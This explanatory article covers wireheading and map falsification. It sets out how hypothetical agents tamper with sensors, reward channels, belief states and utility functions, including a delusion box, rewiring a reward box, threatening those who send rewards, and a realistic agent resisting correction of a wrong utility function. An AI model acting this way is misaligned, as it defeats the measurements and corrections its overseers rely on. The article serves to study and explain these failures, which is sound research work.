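# Wireheading: agents that falsify their model of the world instead of improving the world

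## Agents, their models of the world, and where wireheading comes from

Wireheading is a failure in which a goal-directed system raises the measure of its own success by interfering with whatever produces that measure, instead of doing what its designers cared about. A common example is a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no dirt, which it can do by cleaning or by switching off its camera. Researchers in artificial intelligence took the word from science fiction, which took the idea from experiments on rats, and they now use it for several kinds of interference. Map falsification is the kind that leaves the system with a model of the world that looks better than the world really is. How a design can lead to map falsification depends on how the agent forms its model of the world and uses it to make decisions.

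### The agent loop and the expected-utility rule

An agent, in this literature, is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions according to some measure of how good the results are. Theorists usually divide its operation into time steps. At each step the world is in some state s, which includes facts such as where the dust lies, how much charge the battery holds, and whether the door is shut. The agent has no direct access to s. Its sensors deliver an observation, the data from that time step, which usually covers a small part of the state. A predictive model combines this observation with the record of past observations and actions to produce a belief state, which assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world. A planner then uses the model to forecast the results of each available action and picks the action that scores best on the agent's measure. The action changes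 the world, and the next time step begins with a new observation.

The belief state depends on past actions as well as past observations. Suppose the robot starts at 50 per cent on whether the floor is dirty, and its camera shows a dust-free picture 90 per cent of the time when the floor is clean and 10 per cent of the time when it is dirty. After one dust-free picture, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence) lowers the probability of a dirty floor to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45), or 10 per cent. If the robot covers the lens first, the picture shows no dust whether the floor is clean or dirty. The picture then carries no information about the floor, and a model that accounts for the robot's action leaves the probability at 50 per cent.

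The planner's score is usually an expected utility. A utility function u assigns a number to each state, higher for better ones, and the rule is to choose the action a that maximises

Σₛ P(s | a) · u(s)

The agent scores each action by multiplying the utility of every possible resulting state by the probability of reaching that state if it takes the action, then adding up the products. It takes the action with the highest score. For example, a cleaning robot might assign a utility of 10 to a clean floor and 0 to a dirty one. If its model gives a 0.9 chance of a clean floor after vacuuming and 0.3 after an evening on the charger, the scores are 9 and 3, so the robot vacuums. An agent that plans many steps ahead applies the same rule to whole histories instead of single states.

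The probabilities in that sum come from the agent's own model, and the rule doesn't check them against the world. If an error in the model put the chance of a clean floor after an evening on the charger at 0.95, charging would score 9.5 against 9 and the dust would stay. For this reason, Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, use separate symbols for the true environment (μ) and the agent's beliefs about it (ξ). The agent picks whatever does best under ξ, but what its designers get depends on μ. Everitt and Hutter admit that practical agents are rarely perfect Bayesian reasoners, and study the ideal partly because they expect agents to approach it as they grow more capable.

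### Maps, territories and directions of fit

The Polish-American philosopher Alfred Korzybski remarked in 1931 that "the map is not the territory", adding that a correct map is useful because its structure resembles that of the territory. An agent's world model is its map of the world. The agent can judge its progress only from this model, which can come to show a clean floor in two ways. The floor can become clean and the model can update to match, or the model can change while the floor stays dirty.

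Philosophers draw a related distinction between beliefs and desires. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes a 1957 example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the mistake is in what the man did, but if the detective's record doesn't match the purchases, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record, which should fit the world, while a desire is like the list, which the world should come to fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the usual names for these two directions of fit, mind-to-world and world-to-mind. An agent that falsifies its model of the world is like a detective who hopes the man will buy butter and writes "butter" in the record even though he didn't buy any.

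Sobel and Copp quote the example to attack what later philosophers built on it. Michael Smith had proposed that a belief tends to disappear when a perception contradicts it, whereas a desire tends to persist and move the person to act. Sobel and Copp give two counterexamples. A driver on a hot road sees apparent puddles but still believes the road is dry, and a football fan stops wanting the 49ers to do well when the team starts losing. Smith could require that the driver accept the perception as accurate, but accepting it is itself a belief, so his definition of belief would be circular.

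These objections concern whether direction of fit can define belief and desire, and Sobel and Copp themselves grant that different norms govern the two. The objections seem to matter little for artificial agents, because an engineer who builds a separate predictive model and utility function has decided which of them should track the world. But the parts may not keep to their roles. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) sketch an agent with one subsystem that aims at accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well the agent is doing. If the second becomes too capable relative to the first, the second may try to fool the first. They call this a straw design, and not particularly realistic, because it treats the two subsystems as agents in their own right.

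### Reward and utility

Most work on wireheading concerns reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The designer cares about the diamonds and uses the reward to get the agent to move them. The paper therefore distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which is whatever number reaches the agent.

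A utility function is a rule for evaluating outcomes, while a reward is a piece of data that some physical process has to deliver. Utility and reward are easy to confuse because both are numbers and more is better. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference with chess in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A judge looks at the board and emits an inner reward ř = u(s), which is 1 if the agent has won and −1 if it has lost. The agent receives r = d(ř), where d represents whatever happens to the number on the way. If nothing interferes, r equals u(s). If the agent has tampered with the channel, r can be 1 even when the agent has been checkmated, and an agent that maximises r would treat this as the best possible outcome.

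Herd, Read and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a human example in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*. A person is offered an implant that produces permanent ecstasy, with pauses long enough to eat and none of the usual drawbacks of drugs. Someone who judges the offer by its effect on their present goals will refuse, because those goals would go unmet, while someone who adds up future reward will accept.

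*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* gives reasons to doubt that an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations could work out that its reward only stands for something else. A large reward may mean that the world is satisfactory or that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the humans, and no observation can refute the second reading. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that a planning agent trained by reinforcement learning generally has a goal, but that this goal is usually not to maximise the reward signal. On this view, reward shapes the agent's goals without being one of them. The two claims are compatible because they describe different agents, and which description fits a given trained system is an empirical question.

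Only some reinforcement learners have an explicit model of the world to falsify. Model-based agents learn such a model and plan with it, while model-free agents learn only to estimate how much reward each action will bring in the present situation. Everitt and Hutter note that the distinction is not sharp, because a model-free agent may build a model implicitly in order to make good estimates.

### From rats to software

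In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner were stimulating the brains of rats at McGill University in Montreal. Olds, a postdoctoral student of the psychologist Donald Hebb according to *On ‘modified human agents’*, noticed that one rat kept returning to the place where it had been stimulated. The experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and the rat worked for it energetically and persistently. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* adds that X-ray images suggested the electrode tip was in or near the septal area, though nobody verified the position definitively. In later work rats pressed levers thousands of times an hour and, as *Dopamine and Beyond* reports, chose the stimulation over food and water. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* mentions a disagreement over whether such stimulation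 gave pleasure or only a craving for more, so it is less certain that the rats enjoyed it than popular retellings suggest.

Herd and colleagues credit the word "wireheading" to Larry Niven, who used it in a 1969 science-fiction story for applying electricity directly to the brain's pleasure centres. Niven's wireheads usually die because they neglect their basic needs. Writers on artificial intelligence borrowed the term for agents that subvert their own reward systems, but they have not agreed on what it covers. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) applies it to corruption of almost any internal part of the agent. Everitt and colleagues use it for tampering with the reward function or its output, and have a separate name for tampering with the function's inputs. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines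 it as manipulation of the measurement process, which makes it one kind of reward hacking, where an agent scores well in a way its designers did not intend. A boat-racing program that circles forever to collect the same bonus targets is reward hacking but not wireheading, because its points are counted correctly under a badly chosen scoring rule.

The rats are an imperfect model for map falsification, because the current triggered reward directly and nothing in these accounts suggests that a rat pressing the lever came to believe it had eaten. Virtual reality is a closer parallel. Everitt and colleagues list it among their real examples, on the grounds that people develop it partly to fool their own reward functions about their circumstances.

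### The chain from world to score

Much of the standard theory of rational agents assumes that this sort of interference cannot happen. Demski and Garrabrant compare the standard agent to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. Nothing in the game can affect the player's brain. A real robot's camera, memory and program, however, are physical objects in the world it acts on, so its actions can affect them too. Majha and colleagues start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which is also outside its world. They then move its parts into the world one at a time, and the agent can interfere with each part once it is there. The examples below are all hypothetical.

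| Link | What the agent alters | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | How states of the world turn into data | A surveillance agent that earns reward for low crime short-circuits its cameras (Everitt and Hutter) |
| Observation | The data themselves | An agent replaces all incoming data with the observation that scores highest (Majha and colleagues) |
| Belief update | The routine that turns data into beliefs | A cleaning agent swaps in a routine that always returns the most rewarding belief (Majha and colleagues) |
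| Belief state | The stored probabilities | A cleaning agent edits the memory address that holds its belief about how tidy the room is (Majha and colleagues) |
| Scoring rule | The function that assigns the number | An agent designs its own "manufacturer's update", under which the reward is always at its maximum (Everitt and colleagues) |
| Score | The number | An automated system administrator finds the variable that holds its reward and raises it (Everitt and Hutter) |

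An agent gains from interfering at a link only if the score depends on that link. If the reward came straight from the true state of the room, the robot would gain nothing from a false observation. In practice, a reward function has to work from observations, so a robot penalized for seeing dirt can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. Rewarding the robot for what it believes about the room removes that gain, because closing its eyes gives it no evidence that the mess has gone. But the score now depends on the belief state, which is stored in memory. Majha and colleagues consider whether perfect Bayesian updating would prevent the robot from tampering with that state, and find it unclear. Bayes' rule determines how evidence should change a belief, but a robot that writes directly to the memory address bypasses the rule.

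They also ran simulations on square grids from 7 to 20 cells a side. An agent could search for a dispenser of reward or step on a blue tile that tampered with one link. In one version the tile set every later reward to about 10¹⁶. In others it replaced the reward function, the observations or the sensor function. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went for the tile, while weaker ones sometimes failed to. The agents knew the layout from the start, except for the dispenser's position, so the results are good evidence that a planner will take a shortcut it already knows about, but weak evidence about how readily it would discover one. The simulations didn't test the two belief links, so the case for those remains theoretical.

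A definition of sensor tampering also has to exclude ordinary actions, since a robot changes its camera's images whenever it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues say an agent tampers with a sensor when it moves the relation between the observation and the relevant facts outside the range its designers intended. Taping pictures of diamonds to the camera lens is tampering by this definition. A vacuum cleaner that keeps its camera on the clean half of the room is harder to classify, and Everitt and Hutter call its observations misleading but uncorrupted.

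The subject here is interference with the sensor and the belief state, the first four rows of the table, which leaves the agent with a false picture of the world. An agent that tampers only with the scoring rule or the score may still have an accurate map. For example, its model can represent the floor as filthy while the reward variable is at its maximum. Herd and colleagues use a near-synonym for map falsification, "representation hacking", and give the example of an agent that values fluffy bunnies and finds it easier to simulate them than to maintain a habitat for real ones. Theorists have also imagined an extreme case of sensor tampering, the delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Whether a planner has any use for this device depends on whether it scores plans by the world it predicts or by the beliefs it predicts it will hold.

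## Scoring a plan by the world or by one's later beliefs

A planner can use its model to rank actions in two ways. A world-scoring agent forecasts what the world will be like after each action and picks the action whose forecast has the highest utility. A belief-scoring agent forecasts what it will believe about the world after each action and picks the action that leads to the beliefs with the highest utility. The two rankings are usually the same, so the distinction is easy to miss, but they differ when an action would make the agent believe the world is better than it is.

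### The two scoring rules

World-scoring is the ordinary expected-utility rule, Σₛ P(s | a) · u(s). For belief-scoring, let m stand for a map (a belief state) that the agent might hold after an action a, and m(s) for the probability that this map gives to the state s. The action then scores

Σₘ P(m | a) · Σₛ m(s) · u(s)

The inner sum is the expected utility according to map m, and the outer sum averages this over the maps the agent might end up with. Both rules use P, the agent's present model, because the agent has no other model when it decides. But under belief-scoring, P only predicts which map the agent will have, and that later map provides the probabilities that weight the utilities.

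An agent that will update honestly gets the same score from both rules. Suppose it gives rain a 30 per cent chance and is about to read a perfect forecast. It expects a 30 per cent chance of becoming certain of rain and a 70 per cent chance of becoming certain of dry weather, so its later probability of rain averages 30 per cent. Bayes' rule guarantees that the average of the possible later beliefs m, weighted by how likely each one is, equals the present forecast, so Σₘ P(m | a) · m(s) = P(s | a). Substituting this into the belief-scoring rule gives the world-scoring rule. The scores can differ only if the agent expects to hold beliefs that don't follow from its present model and the same evidence.

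### A flood and a painted gauge

An agent looks after a house beside a river it can't see. The river will run high tonight with probability 0.3. A flood costs 100 if the house is unprotected, while sandbags cost 10 and prevent the damage. Utility is negative cost. The agent can install no gauge, a perfect gauge, or a gauge with the word "low" painted on its face. Both gauges are free.

Without a gauge, leaving the house unprotected has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30. Sandbags cost 10 whether or not the river floods, so the agent always lays them.

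With a perfect gauge, the agent lays sandbags only when the river is high. It pays 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 3. The saving of 7 is the value of the information.

The painted gauge reads "low" every night. If the agent believes the reading, it will leave the sandbags in the shed. The river will still run high three nights in ten, so the expected cost will be 30. But after reading the gauge, the agent will be sure that the river is low and will expect a cost of 0.

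| Arrangement | Expected cost according to the present model | Expected cost according to the later model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gauge | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Perfect gauge | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Painted gauge, believed | 30 | 0 | 30 |

A world-scoring agent ranks the plans by the first column of costs. It puts the painted gauge last, below having no gauge at all, because the paint would lead it to skip a worthwhile precaution. A belief-scoring agent uses the second column and ranks the painted gauge first. Both agents have the same model of the river, utility function and arithmetic.

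The result depends on the agent believing the gauge. If it remembers the paint and takes it into account, the word "low" carries no information, the probability of a high river stays at 0.3, and the agent lays its sandbags at a cost of 10. To benefit from painting, a belief-scoring agent therefore also has to make itself believe the reading, perhaps by erasing its memory of painting or by passing the reading to an updating routine that assumes every gauge is accurate.

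The ranking also depends on when the agent's beliefs are counted. The table uses its beliefs just after it reads the gauge. If the score used its beliefs the next morning instead, and the agent couldn't avoid seeing water in the cellar, painting the gauge would have an expected believed cost of 30 and would come last under both rules. A belief-scoring agent that looks further ahead gains from a false belief only if the belief lasts, so it has a reason to interfere with its view of the cellar as well.

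An agent can score beliefs without having this problem. Everitt and colleagues describe a design that scores future beliefs as the agent's present predictive model would form them. In the flood example, that model includes the paint, so the probability of a high river given a "low" reading would still be 0.3. With no sandbags, the plan would have an expected cost of 30. Painting the gauge scores best only when the agent scores the beliefs its future model would form.

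### What counts as map falsification

The last column of the table suggests an exact definition. For an action a, take the utility the agent expects its later map to show and subtract the utility its present model forecasts for the world:

gap(a) = Σₘ P(m | a) · Σₛ m(s) · u(s) − Σₛ P(s | a) · u(s)

An agent falsifies its map when it takes an action because the action has a positive gap, meaning that it would have chosen something else if the gap had been zero. The painted gauge has a gap of 30. Some agents learn habits by trial and error without forecasting their own beliefs. For them, an outside observer's best model can serve as P, and "because of the gap" means that the habit persisted through training because the false beliefs raised the agent's score.

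The condition about the agent's reasons separates map falsification from honest error. An accurate gauge that rusts and sticks at "low" produces the same false belief and the same flood, but the agent didn't choose the gauge for that effect. Ordinary learning can also change what a goal refers to. Herd and colleagues call this representation drift and give the example of a person who decides that cows are pets and should have the same protection. The person may be mistaken, but didn't adopt the belief to make the world look better.

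Rewriting the utility function is a different failure from falsifying the model of the world, because the agent's model can stay accurate. The same is true of much reward hacking. A reply to Stuart Armstrong's post *Defining AI wireheading* divides reward hacking into gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in how the reward is computed, and tampering, where it changes the process that computes the reward. An agent can game a badly written reward without having any false beliefs.

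Deceiving other people falls outside the definition of wireheading too, since the false beliefs are theirs. An agent could paint a false reading on the river gauge to get a lower premium from a visiting insurer, and use a measuring stick to check the real level for itself. Scoring plans by their effects on the world would not discourage this and might recommend it, since an agent's reasons to keep its own beliefs accurate are not reasons to be honest with others.

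Armstrong's own definition is wider. An agent wireheads if it manipulates the narrow channel meant to measure its intended goal instead of pursuing that goal, and the channel then no longer measures the goal. Armstrong tests this on an imaginary AI that is rewarded for raising air pressure. In his view, the AI would be wireheading if it rewrote its reward counter, altered the wire that feeds the counter, threatened the people who decide what goes down the wire, set the world's barometers to a high reading, or built little domes around the barometers and pumped in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a different kind of failure, because the AI would be changing the atmosphere itself, on the same scale as its goal.

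Few of these plans need a false map. An AI that builds the domes may know that the pressure outside them hasn't changed. It falsifies its map only if its own estimate of atmospheric pressure comes from the barometers and it will go on trusting them. Armstrong raises a borderline case in which the domes grow and merge until one of them covers the planet, and he accepts that at some sizes it will be unclear whether the AI is wireheading. The test for map falsification is whether the AI will come to believe something about the air outside the domes that is false according to its present model, so the size of the domes doesn't matter in itself.

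Armstrong also rejects defining wireheading as any divergence between an agent's true utility and a substitute calculated from its model. He finds this too broad because it covers nearly every case in which a proxy diverges from the goal behind it. The carbon dioxide plan would qualify if the AI's model didn't specify what air is made of. The definition by gap avoids this because both of its terms use the same utility function and start from the same present model. If that model omits the composition of air, both terms omit it and the gap is zero. However, the definition doesn't cover errors that were already in the model when the agent made its plan. Plans that exploit such errors can do just as much damage, even though the agent hasn't made its model any worse.

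Herd and colleagues divide wireheading into motivation hacking, in which an agent edits the system that assigns worth to its actions, and representation hacking, in which it deliberately changes its world model so that the model triggers more predictions of value. They think a planner can in principle avoid motivation hacking by forecasting states of the world and evaluating them with its present motivations, because a forecast of what follows the hack will show its present goals unmet. They think stopping representation hacking would also require designers to define the goals so carefully that simulations can't fulfil them.

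That conclusion seems to conflate two failures. Their example is an agent that values fluffy bunnies and simulates some instead of looking after real ones. If the agent will come to believe the simulated bunnies are real, the plan has a positive gap, and a world-scoring planner that foresees the mistake will give the plan no credit for that belief. If the agent knows they are simulations and its goal accepts them anyway, it has no false belief, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the goal. The extra care over definitions is a remedy for this second failure, a loose goal. Herd and colleagues offer the popularity of video games as weak evidence that people are interested in representation hacking, but players generally know the game isn't real, so games also look more like an example of a loose goal.

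### Hard cases

Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Whether this is map falsification depends on details the example leaves out. If the GPS is the car's only source of information about its position, and its updating routine treats the reading as correct, the car will falsely believe it has arrived, which is map falsification. If the reward depends on the GPS but the planner also uses a camera, the car may know that it is sitting on a motorway and collect the reward anyway, which is sensor tampering with an accurate map. A car that trusted a faulty receiver without seeking out the fault would be making an honest error.

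Everitt and colleagues point out that when an agent and its reward function share an observation, the agent has some reason not to corrupt it, because it may need the information for planning. If they have separate observations, the agent can corrupt the one that determines its reward and still plan with the other. Separating the observations therefore makes the agent less likely to falsify its model of the world but gives it more reason to tamper with sensors.

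A film shows events that aren't happening, but viewers don't ordinarily come to believe in them, so their beliefs stay accurate. The same is true of a virtual-reality headset, as long as the wearer remembers having it on. The experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974 by the philosopher Robert Nozick, would give most people false beliefs about things they care about. It offers any life a person would like to have and hides the fact that the life is unreal. Someone who wants to write a great novel can foresee that, in the machine, they will believe they have written one when they haven't. A world-scoring agent with that goal would stay out of the machine, while a belief-scoring agent would get in. Someone who wants only pleasant experiences could enter without being deceived about anything they care about, because the machine really does supply the experiences.

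Under the definition of sensor tampering that Everitt and colleagues use, turning one's head does not count. Holding a picture up to the camera is harder to classify as tampering, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so they consider only the features that matter for the task. The definition by gap depends instead on what the agent will believe. A robot that turns away from a dirty floor and keeps track of where it is looking still believes that the floor is dirty. If it turns away because its updating routine will treat "no dirt in view" as "no dirt", it falsifies its map.

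Even a belief-scoring agent gains nothing by refusing bad news if it updates honestly, though refusing looks like a clear case of map falsification. Leaving the perfect gauge unread keeps the probability of a high river at 0.3 and the believed cost at 10, while reading it lowers the expected believed cost to 3, so the agent would want to read it.

An agent that scores plans by its later beliefs can gain by refusing reports if its map shows everything as intact until a loss is reported. Suppose the map shows 100 distant paper clips, each with a 20 per cent chance of having been destroyed, and the agent removes a clip only when a report of its loss arrives. If the agent keeps listening, it expects the map to end up showing 80 clips. If it cuts off the reports, the map will go on showing 100. An agent whose map already allowed for the likely losses would expect to end up with an estimate of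 80 either way.

An agent whose probabilities are correct given what it knows can also score higher by refusing information. Suppose it earns a point whenever it is at least 60 per cent sure that the river is low. Without a gauge it is 70 per cent sure, so it always gets the point. With a perfect gauge it gets the point only when the river is low, which is 70 per cent of the time, so it will avoid the gauge. The score's threshold causes this, and an expected utility has no such threshold.

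### Paper clips that draw on their own map

The destroyed clips come from a satirical dialogue posted online. It begins with talking paper clips in a room with two machines. One machine looks out of the window and draws each paper clip it sees on a map. The other counts the clips on the map and shows the total on a brass counter. The clips in the room want this total to be as high as possible.

The group hears that colleagues have made 100 paper clips too far away for the machine to detect. A middle-ranking clip wants to add them to the map so that the group doesn't stop caring about clips it can't observe. A senior clip forbids it, on the grounds that only the fixed machinery may touch the paper. A junior clip draws them in anyway, sees the counter rise, and keeps drawing.

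In the next scene the group has a better machine, which reads messages in English and can detect every lie. The junior clip gets another idea when a true message arrives in French and has to be translated before the machine can use it. Later, a rival group that cares about accuracy asks why the clips destroyed the relay that was bringing reports of losses from Sirius, and the senior clip answers that listening would have lowered the count.

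The satire reflects a serious design problem. If only fixed machinery can change the agent's map of the world, the map will leave out much of what an intelligent agent could work out. But if the agent can use its full intelligence to revise the map, and the map determines its score, it can also revise the map just to raise its score.

In the argument that followed, one side held that this is a general problem for agents that maximise a utility function. On this view, an agent knows the world only through its model of it, so saying that the agent achieves its goals can only mean that the model comes to show them achieved. If the agent can alter the model, nothing stops it from falsifying the model instead of improving the world.

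The other side replied that the agent already has a map when it decides, and that this map can include facts about the maps it might have later. The junior clip can predict that there will be 100 more drawings on the paper but no more clips in the world. A sufficiently detailed map shows a clip and a drawing of a clip as separate items, so a goal can refer to the clips, and the agent can recognise the high count on the future map as a mistake.

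The pessimists are right that the agent can see the world only through a map, and that any score it acts on must come from one. But their conclusion follows only if the score comes from the map the agent will have after it acts. This is true of the clips in the story, whose counter scans the paper after the junior clip has finished drawing. It is also true of an agent whose goal is to maximise a reward that some device will compute from its later beliefs. It is not true of a planner that scores its forecasts with the map it has now.

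The pessimists' better objection is that many states of the world can lead to the same state of the map, so the agent could not tell them apart. This objection fails if only the later map lacks the distinction. Once the gauge is painted, the agent will have the same beliefs on nights of high water as on nights of low water, but when it decides whether to paint, its present model still separates the two and gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The objection succeeds if the present model lacks the distinction as well, because scoring plans by the world protects the agent only against falsehoods that it can recognise with its present model. Suppose the agent has only ever seen low readings together with dry cellars, and its model treats the reading as if it were the river. It will forecast that paint lowers the water and give the painted gauge an expected cost of zero, even though it scores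 plans by the world. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example of someone who tries to make it rain by carrying an umbrella.

A related exchange concerned an imaginary program in the Game of Life, a simulated universe of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The program has a complete description of this universe, including the computer it runs on. It searches for an output that provably leads to many paper clips, produces that output, and halts. A critic suggested that it might find an output that launches a glider, a small moving pattern of cells, into the part of the computer that stores the goal, altering the goal so that it counts as met. The defender answered that the program checks each candidate output against the goal as it is now written, so it would reject one that changed the goal and produced no clips.

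The defender seems to be right about this program, which is enough to refute the claim that every goal-directed system must wirehead. The critic then argued that the program is narrow and that wireheading is a problem for systems that can improve themselves. Another participant noted that the program takes no input from its surroundings. These are fair limits on the example. A useful agent keeps observing and revising its model, so the guarantee has to hold for every version of that model.

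*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* points out that an agent that plans with its present model also uses that model to judge repairs to it. The post describes an agent whose model wrongly predicts that certain forbidden actions will end in disaster. The training process deliberately leaves this error in place, and the model contains enough information about the training for the agent to know this. When the agent considers correcting the error, it predicts that it would then take forbidden actions. The uncorrected model predicts that those actions would end in disaster, so the agent rejects the correction.

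On this account, an agent could know that its model is wrong and not care. The argument requires the agent to have knowledge that it doesn't use when it scores plans. This is impossible for an ideal expected-utility maximiser, whose probabilities reflect everything it knows, but a trained system might well be less consistent. Scoring plans by the world rather than by its later beliefs would remove a reason for such a system to make its model worse, but wouldn't always give it a reason to improve the model.

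### Judging plans by the utility function held now

The same choice between present and future arises for the utility function. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that agents built by reinforcement learning will often act against people's goals, because they aim to maximise expected reward, which isn't what people want. His alternative, the observation-utility maximiser, forecasts the whole history of actions and observations that each plan would produce, then scores that history with a utility function.

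Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with a box that issues rewards. Suppose the designers build the box into the agent, make it able to infer what people would want to reward, and even have it penalize attempts to modify it. An agent that understands the situation and aims for high output from the box will still have a motive to take control of it. The agent could instead use the box in its present form to score the futures it forecasts. For example, if a day's work would make the box output 8 and rewiring the box would make it output 1,000, an agent that wants high output will rewire it. An agent that scores its plans with the present box would give it a description of a day on which the agent rewired the box and left the work undone, and the present box might score that day at 0.

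Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that the agent has a reason to defeat each of the many ways one can try to guard a reward signal, yet this change of design makes the problem vanish. *clarifying wireheading terminology* explains why the change covers so many cases. Several kinds of wireheading all happen because the agent tries to raise its future reward signal and counts interference with that signal as a real gain. A planner that evaluates the future with its current model of value does not try to raise that signal.

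Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed the idea as theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In one of their models, every action also sets the agent's utility function for the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Its best policy is to adopt a function that returns 1 for everything. This gives a total score of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whatever happens in the world. With γ = 0.9, the total is 10.

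The realistic agent defined by Everitt, Filan and colleagues scores all future steps with its present utility function and takes into account that its later self will act on whatever function it has then. They prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, any modifications it makes will leave its later choices optimal by the original function. The proof assumes that the modifications don't themselves affect what the agent observes or how much utility it assigns. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its utility to 1 permanently. A hedonistic agent, which scores each future step with the function it will have at that step, uses the bug. The realistic agent leaves the setting alone because it foresees that its later self would no longer have any reason to win at chess.

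Both features of the realistic agent are necessary. An agent that uses its present function but doesn't foresee how a modification would change its behaviour is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard had already shown that an agent won't rewrite its utility function if it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement by its present values. Everitt, Filan and colleagues removed the need for that condition. On their account, every optimal policy is safe in this respect, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

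A drawback of this protection is that if the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it, for the same reason that it resists corrupting the function.

Herd and colleagues doubt that the protection would be complete in practice. People who have enjoyed new pleasures can come to value the general idea of a new source of pleasure. Someone who accurately imagines life with a wireheading device may therefore find it attractive by their present values. This is consistent with the theorems, under which the agent follows its present values, whatever those are. Herd and colleagues also worry that forecasting a whole future for every line of thought could be too slow, so they suggest a hybrid agent that directs its thoughts with quick learned estimates and saves full forecasts for actions. Such an agent would still fully evaluate a plan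 to modify itself before carrying it out, provided that the quick estimates hadn't already steered it away from the considerations against the plan.

None of these results prevents an agent from tampering with its observations. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't stop the chess agent from altering the chessboard program so that it reports wins. The agent's utility function would be intact, but it would assign the highest utility to a false report. Dewey's design has the same weakness, because its utility function applies to what the agent observes and does. If that function assigns −100 to seeing water in the cellar and 0 to seeing a dry cellar, the agent can get a perfect score from its current function by taping a picture of a dry cellar over the camera.

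In principle the designers could prevent this, since the history includes the agent's actions and the function could give no credit for anything the agent sees after taping over its camera. But they would then have to recognise every sequence of actions that amounts to the same trick. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's delusion box represents all such tricks as a single device that can turn any observation into any other.

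## Agents that value their observations: the delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau used the delusion box to work out which kinds of agent would fake their own inputs if they had complete control over them. They compared four agents that differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future, and argued that all of them would use the box except the one that wants only to learn.

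### The box and the program inside it

Ring and Orseau divide everything outside the agent into two parts. The inner environment is the ordinary world, and the box sits between that world and the agent. At each step the inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

The agent itself writes d. Its action consists of a program for the box to run and an ordinary action, such as a movement, for the inner environment. At the start, d is the identity function, which passes every observation through unchanged. The agent that looks after a house by a river could replace it with a program that turns every picture of the cellar into a picture of a dry cellar. The inner environment has no access to this program.

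The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists and has to learn this from the results of its actions. P(DB) is the probability it assigns to the box existing. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored until P(DB) is high enough for their arguments to hold.

All four agents are variants of AIXI. Each begins with a prior ρ, which assigns a probability to every program that might be producing its observations, and rules out the programs that are inconsistent with what it observes. It then takes the action with the highest expected sum of future utilities, where a horizon function sets the weight of each future step.

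| Agent | Utility at a step | Weight of future steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | 1 for a fixed number of steps, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once, and otherwise 0 | Halves with every step |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 for a fixed number of steps, then 0 |
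| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the prior probability of the whole history h | 1 for a single step at a fixed distance, otherwise 0 |

### Faked rewards and faked goals

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Whether it gains by trying depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let r be the average reward per step that it would earn honestly in a world with a box. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and, at worst, 0 if it doesn't. The attempt is therefore worth at least P(DB). If the agent stays honest, it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so honesty is worth at most

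P(DB) · r + (1 − P(DB)) · 1

The box is certainly the better choice once P(DB) is larger than this. Moving the P(DB) terms to one side gives P(DB) · (2 − r) > 1, or

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that averages 0.6 from honest work will use the box by the time it is about 71 per cent sure that the box exists. The threshold is 50 per cent if honest work yields nothing, and about 95 per cent if it yields 0.95.

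These figures are upper limits, because the derivation assumes that the agent gets a perfect reward for honest work whenever there is no box. If the agent instead gets a reward of 0.6 for honest work, with or without a box, and nothing for a failed attempt, it switches to trying the box once the probability that one exists passes 60 per cent. But the program for the box is separate from the ordinary action, so the agent might be able to keep working while it tries the box, and then any probability above zero would be enough.

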